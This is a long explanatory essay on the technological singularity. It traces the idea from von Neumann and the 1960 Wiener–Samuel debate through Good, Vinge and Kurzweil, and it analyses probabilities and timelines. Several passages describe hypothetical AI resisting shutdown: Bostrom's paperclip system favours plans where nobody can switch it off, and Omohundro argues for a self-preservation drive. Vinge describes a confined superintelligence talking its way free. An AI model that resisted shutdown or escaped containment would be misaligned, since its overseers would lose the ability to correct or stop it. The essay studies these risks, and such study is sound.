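# The technological singularity and the fear of machines turning against their makers

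## What the singularity is, and the three positions on it

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point after which self-improving intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or control. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. People mostly take one of three positions: it will never happen, it might happen, or it will happen eventually. Many of them also have in mind a robot revolt, in which machines become conscious, resent their makers and attack them. The revolt and the singularity are separate ideas, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing them up.

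### Von Neumann's remark and Eden's three components

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a sentence in a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and electronic computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

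The sentence does not mention thinking machines. It appears in a passage on von Neumann's character, just after his worry that later generations might stop caring about abstract science. In his similarly broad 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had used up its safety margin, the room to keep spreading over more territory. Ulam was also paraphrasing from memory, and he hedged his wording. Later writers made the claim more definite. The computer scientist Amnon Eden, for instance, describes von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival, which is more than Ulam reported.

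Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compared the accounts that followed and concluded that all the careful ones share three components. The first is acceleration: some quantity grows faster and faster, though authors disagree about which (intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output). The second is discontinuity, a break in history that may take hours or decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outside observer can see. The third is superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An earlier overview by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, spoke of "an event or phase" and left superintelligence out of the definition, taking it to be implied.

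Dropping any one component produces a different claim. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the break, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity on a cosmic scale. The wiki of the forum LessWrong describes a related classification by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (the statistician I. J. Good, in 1965). Two people arguing about "the singularity" can therefore mean different things, such as a growth curve and a limit on prediction.

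The superintelligence could be a machine that surpasses people, or it could emerge from people enhancing their own minds and bodies until their descendants count as posthuman. An extract from the 2012 overview on the website Eden Study describes both software minds that improve themselves in a runaway process and posthumans who conquer ageing, disease and death. The overview notes that writers usually portray the machine version as dark and the human version as bright, so the term "singularity" covers both a threat to human existence and its opposite. The two versions overlap a little. The overview includes "uploads", working copies of human brains in software, in the human version, although an upload would run on a computer like any other program. The fear of machines turning against their makers belongs to the machine version.

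### Self-improvement, with and without an explosion

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build an even better one. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up instead of fading out. People often confuse the two, but simple arithmetic shows how they differ.

Recursive self-improvement can fade out. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a system's ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never reach 20, however many rounds there are. Suppose instead that every round doubles the system's ability and takes half as long as the one before, so the rounds last 12 months, then 6, then 3. All the rounds together fit inside 24 months, so on paper the system's ability passes every finite level by then. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. A real system would hit some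 limit of energy or materials first, but it might improve a great deal before it did.

Ordinary exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, is much slower. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculated that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need twenty. He contrasts this with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence passes the thousandfold mark just before the end of month 18 and heads to infinity at month 18. The proposed growth is large as well as fast. Thorstad cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

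A curve of this kind can fit the data for a long time and still give a wrong forecast. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose so steeply in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. He cites a later projection that it will level off at around 11 billion. So evidence that AI is improving quickly, or even that AI helps to improve AI, doesn't settle whether the improvement will explode. That depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

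### Never, possible, a matter of time

Each of the three positions is a claim about how likely a singularity is. People who hold the never position put the chance at or near zero, either because they think a singularity is impossible in principle or because they expect progress to level off. Those who hold the possible position put it somewhere in the middle, since a singularity depends on conditions that may fail. Those who hold the matter-of-time position put it close to 100%, provided that civilisation does not collapse first. Someone can therefore hold the matter-of-time position and still give the singularity only about a 60% chance overall, if they put the chance of an earlier collapse at 40%.

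"Never" can mean that logic, physics or the nature of minds rules a singularity out, or only that it is too far off to worry about. EBSCO's *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia article, reports that many experts doubt such an event "could ever become reality", which fits either meaning. This ambiguity makes Thorstad hard to place. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and he recommends low credence in it, but he says his reasons do not make it physically impossible. The press would probably describe his position as "never", but by his own statement it is at the low end of "possible".

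Whether someone calls the singularity unlikely, possible or nearly certain depends heavily on the time span, which people tend to leave out. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a singularity each year would put the chance at about 10% within a decade, about 63% within a century and more than 99.9% within a thousand years. With that same belief, she may tell a minister planning the next budget "don't count on it", a historian "quite possibly" and a philosopher "it's only a matter of time".

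"Possible" is an even broader position, covering both people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90%, who would presumably want very different policies. In *The Singularity* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the legal scholar John Danaher put the chance of AI that exceeds human intelligence at about 75%, but felt unable to give a figure for an intelligence explosion. He added that a 10% chance of an explosion would be enough to deserve attention, whereas the chance of his car turning into a shark would not. Asking how likely something must be before anyone should prepare for it is more useful than asking whether it is possible.

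In 2026 a further view became common among the heads of AI companies, that the singularity is already here. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so in July, while describing an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Like Chaisson, he accepts the acceleration but more or less drops the idea of a break. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity "has now begun". In the lecture, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he pointed to AI systems that propose solutions to old mathematical problems, help to design viruses and drugs, and operate laboratory equipment. He expects the whole of science to speed up.

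These large claims are mostly about acceleration. They include much less about a machine far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, and they look premature by Eden's definition or Thorstad's. Several researchers made the same point in comments that the journalist Shivam collected in *AI singularity explained* in July 2026. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Altman himself had been more careful a year earlier, when he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. Someone who holds the never position could accept nearly everything on Clark's list and still deny that an explosion will follow.

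### Whether it comes, and whether it goes badly

Altman also expects the singularity to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", as he put it in a podcast interview that ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. Firm belief in a singularity can thus go with very little fear of it, and Danaher's framework makes clear why. He splits the subject into three theses, each of them one point on a scale:

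- The explosion thesis is that each AI system will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Lower on the scale lie AI that exceeds human intelligence without an explosion, AI that only matches it, and no human-level AI at all.
- According to the unfriendliness thesis, AI above the human level would very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against ours.
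- The inevitability thesis holds that people cannot avoid creating such an unfriendly system.

The third thesis concerns the arrival of a hostile or harmful AI, whereas the matter-of-time position, with which it is easily confused, concerns the arrival of a singularity, good or bad. Kurzweil, whom Danaher counts among the optimists, can therefore regard the singularity as certain and reject the inevitability thesis altogether. Danaher also separates a strong form of the thesis, in which the unfriendly system has the power to carry out its goals, from a weaker one in which people manage to contain it.

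One argument that AI would be unfriendly is that the range of possible minds is vast and most of them would not share human values. Danaher points out that this wrongly assumes every possible mind is equally likely, since designers do not pick minds at random. A better argument, from Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, is that a highly intelligent being could have nearly any final goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure good conduct. Some philosophers disagree, holding that more intelligent beings would have more accurate moral beliefs and that these beliefs would move them to act well. Danaher has some sympathy with that view but isn't sure it is right.

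Two probabilities are in play, then, and the risk is their product:

P(disaster through a singularity) = P(singularity) × P(disaster, if there is a singularity)

A person who thinks the singularity is 90% likely, with a 1% chance of ending in disaster, puts the overall risk of disaster at 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Her neighbour thinks the singularity is only 20% likely but would have a 50% chance of ending in disaster, so he puts the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. His estimate is about eleven times hers, even though he thinks a singularity is much less likely. Pollsters who asked only whether a singularity is coming would wrongly conclude that she has more reason to worry.

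The same calculation can be done with Danaher's estimates, though he doesn't do it himself. He puts the probability of AI above the human level at 0.75 and thinks such a system would more likely than not have goals opposed to ours. Multiplying these gives a probability of more than 37% for an unfriendly AI. A disaster would also require the AI to have the power to act on its goals. Danaher distinguishes intelligence from power, and a contained system could have terrible goals but no means of pursuing them.

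Sceptics often dispute the second probability without saying so. For example, the science writer Michael Shermer (2017) objected that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps. The objection has force, because a scenario that needs ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening. But that figure covers only one scenario, and the overall chance of disaster is higher if several different chains lead to it. The objection also doesn't affect the first probability, since a person can accept all of Shermer's doubts about catastrophe and still expect an intelligence explosion.

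### Why control can fail without feelings or malice

Sentience is the capacity to feel or have experiences, as distinct from the capacity to solve problems. Autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out a function without human input while it runs. A thermostat has a little autonomy and, as far as anyone can tell, no sentience. Being sentient doesn't make something a threat to human control, as sheep show. The robot revolt requires machines with feelings and a will of their own, but loss of control means only that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whatever its motives.

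Bostrom's 2003 example, which Eden quotes, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in the goal. If the system compares plans by how many paperclips each would yield, it ranks a plan in which nobody can switch the factory off above one in which someone switches it off at noon, because the factory would make more paperclips. For the same reason, it favours plans that use more of the earth's material, including material that people need. None of this requires the system to be angry or conscious, or to have any view about human beings.

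Eden concludes that the danger lies in indifference, and that nearly all serious accounts of the singularity reject the robot revolt. His analogy is the sea mink, which hunters drove extinct without setting out to. In comments collected by Shivam, the economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. He may well be right, which would count against a robot revolt. But the paperclip factory would be just as dangerous, because its goal also came from people.

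The argument applies only to a system that can plan, can act on the world, and has a goal that human interference would hinder. Eden notes that the best-known case for self-preservation as a basic drive, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, applies only to systems that improve themselves and pursue a measurable goal, and only under particular circumstances such as free-market competition. A program that answers one question and stops may fall outside it. However, harm may not require general intelligence. Danaher thought that a system naive about nearly everything but very competent at killing people would be bad enough.

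## Wiener and Samuel, 1960: can a machine act against its maker?

In 1960 the journal *Science* published two articles that disagreed about whether a machine can act against its maker. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that machines able to learn were already escaping their makers' full control. His main example was IBM's checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at the company. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and does only what its programmer put into it.

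### The revolt before computers

The story of machines overthrowing people is much older than the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863 and reworked it as "The Book of the Machines", a large part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). He treated machines as an evolving species bred by people. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads Butler's text as a satire of Darwin's theory about machines displacing people. Butler's machines don't need to fight, because people feed them, repair them and keep making them more complicated, until it is unclear who is serving whom.

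Butler also considered whether such machines would be conscious. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he pointed out that kittens mistake a moving shoestring for a living thing. He wondered whether people were also mechanisms, so intricate that it is easier to call them alive. If so, a machine could become as alive as anything else. He saw that this meant either nothing has a mind or every molecule does, and he settled on the second view. His machines would therefore be sentient, but so would every other object, to some degree.

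*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science-fiction stories, dates the idea that machines might "develop a consciousness and turn on their makers" to *Erewhon*, but the description better fits *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In it, a factory makes artificial workers who have no feelings until one of its scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The robots then rise up and kill everyone but one man. Sentience matters to the plot because robots that felt nothing would have had no reason to resent their makers.

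### Turing expects the machines to take control

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) applied Butler's idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme. He asked listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described.

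The last step does not follow, because a mind can be much better than ours without controlling anything. Turing did not say how the machines would gain control. In his other broadcast that year, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that people would feel greatly humbled even then. He thought this danger would come within the next thousand years, if it came at all.

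Gonçalves argues that Turing was being both ironic and serious, mocking intellectuals who feared for their position while believing that the machines were possible. This seems plausible, given that Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His forecast doesn't depend on the machines having feelings. In the 1950 paper he granted that consciousness was mysterious, but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think.

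### Wiener's argument

Wiener supplied the mechanism that Turing had left out. He began with the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Many people inferred that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, and so they dismissed Butler's warnings. Wiener thought they were picturing the wrong kind of machine. The machines of Butler's day had only power, whereas the new ones could also think and communicate to some degree.

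Wiener's argument has three parts, and he took the first from games. Nobody can play checkers by working through every possible line to the end, so a simple program scores each legal move. It gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, then makes the move with the highest total. An opponent soon finds such a program rigid. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would best have separated its past wins from its losses, then plays on with those. Tricks that used to beat it may then fail. According to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours, using strategies the programmers had not foreseen.

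Wiener acknowledged the limits of game-playing programs. The checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used one strategy throughout, and the chess programs played like fair amateurs. He expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of thinking for a long time. His argument therefore requires only a machine that is better than its maker at one task, not a superintelligence.

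The second part concerns time. Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. The trouble is that "later" may come after the machine has finished. He compared this to a driver who cannot react before the car hits the wall. A more surprising comparison is with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient has sound muscles but no sense of where his limbs are, and so cannot stand up. By the same logic, an off switch that works is not enough. The operator must also know when to press it, and must find out in time:

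time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

Even a slow machine can harm its owner. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory set to maximize output makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt by the time he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory also illustrates the third part, that a machine pursues the goal people gave it even if they meant something else. The owner wanted profit but gave the machine the goal of making bottles. Wiener's gravest example was nuclear war. A machine that decides when to launch would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener likened this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The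 Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He wrote that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's machines, like Bostrom's paperclip factory, need no feelings to do harm. He made that clearer in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He noted that people often think only self-conscious beings can learn, but his own definition of learning doesn't mention consciousness. By that definition, a system learns if it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule and adjusts the rule to improve its performance by some measure.

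One passage of the 1960 article does sound more like a revolt. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his less intelligent Roman master, and said that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve. If he meant that machines will have interests of their own, as the Greek did, this is the weakest part of the article, because he gave no reason to think so. The passage is easier to defend if he meant only that a master gives up some control in return for better help. A servant who only follows orders is useless when the orders don't cover the case, and one who can handle such cases must use his own judgement.

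### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic or have a will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

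The genie was presumably a dig at Wiener, who had mentioned the one in the *Arabian Nights*. But Wiener used magic to illustrate instructions being taken too literally. His favourite example was the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it, though the broom has no ill will towards him. Journalists also blurred the difference between literal obedience and malice. Burck's (1964) *Fortune* feature, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, listed the apprentice alongside Frankenstein's monster, who hates his maker, as examples of a single age-old fear.

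Samuel evidently assumed that a machine would need a will to act against its maker, and that only people have one. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

### What Samuel put into the checkers program

Samuel's own program is a good test of the slogan that nothing comes out which has not been put in. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete, partly redundant list of board features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the program played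 various opponents, including itself, and learned from its wins and losses.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the division of labour. Suppose the program scores only two features, the lead in pieces and the lead in available moves, each with a starting weight of 1. Move A wins a piece but loses two available moves. Move B wins no pieces but gains one available move.

| | Score of move A | Score of move B | Program plays |
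|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning (weights 1 and 1) | 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | B |
| After learning (weights 5 and 1) | 5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 3 | 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | A |

The programmer chose the features, the goal of winning and the rule for changing the weights, but he did not choose the 5 or move A. Samuel would be right to say that both follow from what he put in, and Wiener would be right to say that Samuel didn't know they would follow. "Put in" can mean that the result follows from the instructions, or that the programmer had it in mind. Samuel's slogan is true in the first sense, but his program is a counterexample to it in the second.

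The statistician I. J. Good made a similar point about proofs in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the cliché that a computer does only what people program it to do had "begun to wear thin". He described a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which works by showing that the triangle is congruent to its mirror image. The proof follows from axioms that people supplied, but Good counted it among those better than the programmers would have thought of.

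The "sense of direction" that Samuel gave his program bears on Wiener's point about wrong goals. Samuel wanted the program to win quickly, but his original scoring rule rewarded only winning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* explains that an earlier version could be slow in the middle of a game because it had no way to find the fastest win. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a position's value for each step of look-ahead. If a win is worth 100 and each step deducts 1, a win three steps away scores 97 and one twenty steps away scores 80, so the program goes for the nearer one. Without the deduction, both would score 100.

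This was a small case of Wiener's problem, and Samuel solved it easily. He could watch the games, see what was wrong and change the program before the next one, and the mistakes did no harm in the meantime. The case supports his view that programmers can correct their mistakes, but only where they have the time and information to do so. We can learn little from checkers about what happens otherwise, because the game has an agreed definition of winning and the moves affect nothing outside it. Even at this limited task, Samuel's program wasn't outstanding, and he reported in a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay checkers masters.

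### Which premises each man needs

Wiener needs three premises for his warning:

- A learning machine can arrive at strategies that its maker did not foresee.
- In some uses the harm will be done before anyone can step in.
- The goal in the machine can differ from the goal its maker intended.

Samuel's argument contradicts none of these three claims. His checkers program establishes the first, and his remark about subsidiary intentions explains it, since a programmer need not work out everything that follows from his rules. The second depends on where people use the machine, and a machine without a will can act just as fast. The third is consistent with Samuel's statement that the machine's intentions are the programmer's "as specified in advance", because the factory owner told his machine to make bottles.

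To refute Wiener, Samuel would have needed a stronger claim, such as that programmers can foresee the important consequences of their rules, or that they can always stop the machine in time. Both claims would have been reasonable for most computers of 1960, but they don't follow from a machine's lack of a will. Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical humanity also leaves out the possibility Wiener had in mind, that a machine with no will could do damage by following its rules.

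Samuel did refute the idea of a robot revolt. He argued that a machine's aims come from people, as Agrawal did in 2026, and Wiener's remarks about slaves and Butler had invited that reply. The two men were also partly arguing about blame. Samuel (1981) complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings" in a March 1981 letter to the mathematician P. R. Masani, sent with comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of the machine came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. But a badly specified war game is a human failing too, and Wiener's 1960 article is largely about such failings.

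Samuel's view had not softened after twenty years. He accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in his later years, and thought the good computers had done showed that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified. Computers had done good, but that is weak evidence against Wiener, because his warning applied only to machines that learn and that run where people cannot intervene in time. Two uneventful decades of payroll and data processing did little to test it.

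### Good's proviso

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about machines that people design, while Good considered what would happen once machines designed other machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, where Samuel also worked, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

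Good's 1962 essay described the steps. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, matching a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and matching the baby Newton would take only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a limit, but thought this was unlikely.

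The essay also addresses Samuel's objection about the will, although Good does not mention the 1960 exchange. He considers the claim that nobody can properly motivate a machine, because it feels no pleasure or pain. He answers that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel. He leaves the question of sentience open because his argument works either way.

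In 1965 Good described both the intelligence explosion and the problem of control in one short passage. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. (Chalmers formalized this argument in 2010.) The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

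Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out that people who quote the passage often leave out that condition. They also tend to omit the opening sentence of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good stated that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought people needed the machine but that it was safe only if the condition was met, and he did not show how to meet it.

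Good's condition is odd because he expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. If the machine is already docile, its advice is probably honest, but people already have most of what they wanted. If it isn't docile, they would have to check the advice of something far cleverer than themselves. Good's idea makes most sense if people use a machine they can still check to help them control its successor.

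Wiener's worries then apply to every redesign, since each new machine needs the right aim and people have less time to notice a mistake. If each redesign had a 95% chance of keeping the original aim, the chance of keeping it through ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Samuel could still say that every intention in the tenth machine derives from the instructions people gave the first, but by then no person would have written the rules that turned those instructions into intentions.

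Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, who quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), agreed that such a machine would set off a runaway increase in intelligence, but he did not expect it to be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

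## Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy: the case that it is only a matter of time

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from graphs of computing power. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found Kurzweil's forecast so believable that he asked scientists to give up some of their research.

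### Vinge's four routes and his deadline

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arrive in four ways. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or a large network could wake up together with its users. People could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. The runaway that Vinge described requires only minds that are good at creating better minds, not sentience, although his talk of waking makes it sound like a claim about sentience.

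Vinge took the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But three of them, as he noted, depend largely on better hardware, so they would probably stall together. If each of the four routes had a 50% chance and all were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about 94%. If the three hardware routes succeed or fail together, that chance drops to 75%.

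Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of hardware. Charles Platt had pointed out that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been saying greater-than-human intelligence was no more than thirty years away. Vinge therefore named specific years, saying he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The range was reasonable given how little anyone knew about the brain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did far more than people assumed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. A thousandfold gap is about 10 doublings, and a ten-billionfold gap is about 33. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes around 2007 and the second around 2042.

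Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Designers might fail to automate their increasingly complex work, and hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful computers but no singularity. He was certain only that if a singularity can happen, it will.

### Why he thought a ban would fail

Vinge believed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that a law against the advance would only ensure that someone else got it first.

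Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to keep developing AI. Continuing gives a country a lead if its rival stops, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival doesn't. So both continue, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This reasoning is strong for ordinary advances, such as better chip-design software, which are useful immediately and frighten nobody, but it is weaker for the last step, building a superhuman machine. A government convinced that such a machine would end the human era, including its own rule, would gain nothing by building one first. It would want to stop if it could be sure that its rivals had stopped too. Vinge's conclusion therefore holds only if governments doubt the danger or cannot check on each other. Both are plausible, but he did not argue for either, and inspections might make checking possible.

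Vinge didn't expect people to be able to contain the machine either. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed physical confinement or built-in rules. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year in the house would feel like about 32 seconds to the masters, and within a few years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

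### Kurzweil's doublings

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to show from the historical record that the acceleration would continue. His law is that each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for producing the next, so the process speeds up exponentially. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, but he thought that by 2001 major changes in technology took only a few years.

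Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade of the century would then bring 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, the second 40, and the next five years another 40, which makes a century of progress in 25 years. The same sum for the whole century is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

which is where he got his "twenty thousand years of progress". He counted each decade at its final speed, and smooth growth would give about 14,800 years, but that hardly matters. The bigger problem is that nobody has an agreed measure of a year of progress, so nobody can check either figure.

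Computing power is much easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 twentieth-century machines. The figure had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. His dates follow from counting doublings from the value his formula gives for 2000.

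| What $1,000 buys | Calculations per second | Year | Doublings since the row above | Average time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer of 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2000 | | |
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 23 | 12 months |
| Ten billion human brains | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 | 33 | 9 months |

These dates are less sensitive to error than they look. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, matching it would take ten more doublings, or about ten years. If doublings never got faster than one a year, the date in the last row would move from 2049 to 2056.

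However, the table covers only hardware, which Kurzweil called necessary but not sufficient. His favourite plan for the software was to scan the brain from inside with billions of robots the size of blood cells, then copy it. He expected those robots by 2030. The wait for software presumably explains why he predicted human-level AI for 2029 rather than 2023.

His other famous date is 2045, when he expects people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). A billionfold increase between 2029 and 2045 would take about 30 doublings, or one every six months or so. But his 2001 formula gives only about a two-millionfold rise in computing per dollar over those sixteen years. The remaining factor of 500 would have to come from something else, such as higher spending or better software, so 2045 follows from the curves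 much less directly than 2023 does.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had first predicted 2029 in 1999. In an interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by ZME Science, he called that estimate "actually conservative" because Elon Musk had said two years. The size of the change is less settled than its date. PC Gamer's report on the same interview gave the expansion of intelligence by 2045 as a millionfold rather than a billionfold.

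The 2024 book also predicts a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best human experts, according to a review on the legal website JD Supra. Kurzweil probably places the singularity sixteen years later because his version requires more than a very clever machine. TIME describes it as the moment when people merge with AI through brain interfaces.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting in his 2001 essay that by the century's second decade computers would be able to read on their own, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. That is fairly close to how companies later trained language models, though he expected computers to understand more by then than they did. Brain scanning, which he thought was the most compelling route to machine intelligence, has contributed far less.

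### Does the trend have to continue?

In a 2008 essay for a special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that believers in the singularity extend a past trend without arguing that it must continue. Kurzweil himself gave rabbits in Australia as an example of a trend that stops, because they multiply only until they run out of food and space.

Kurzweil had already replied to this in his essay. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, described one such curve, and he expected it to end by 2019. But he counted the chip as the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology levelled off, another took over, and he expected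 three-dimensional circuits to come next.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computing must stop improving when Moore's law ends. It doesn't quite answer Nordmann, because four successful handovers are also a past trend and don't guarantee a fifth.

Nordmann's charge is a little unfair, since Kurzweil did offer a mechanism. His model assumes that computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The more knowledge people have, therefore, the faster they gain it, which gives exponential growth.

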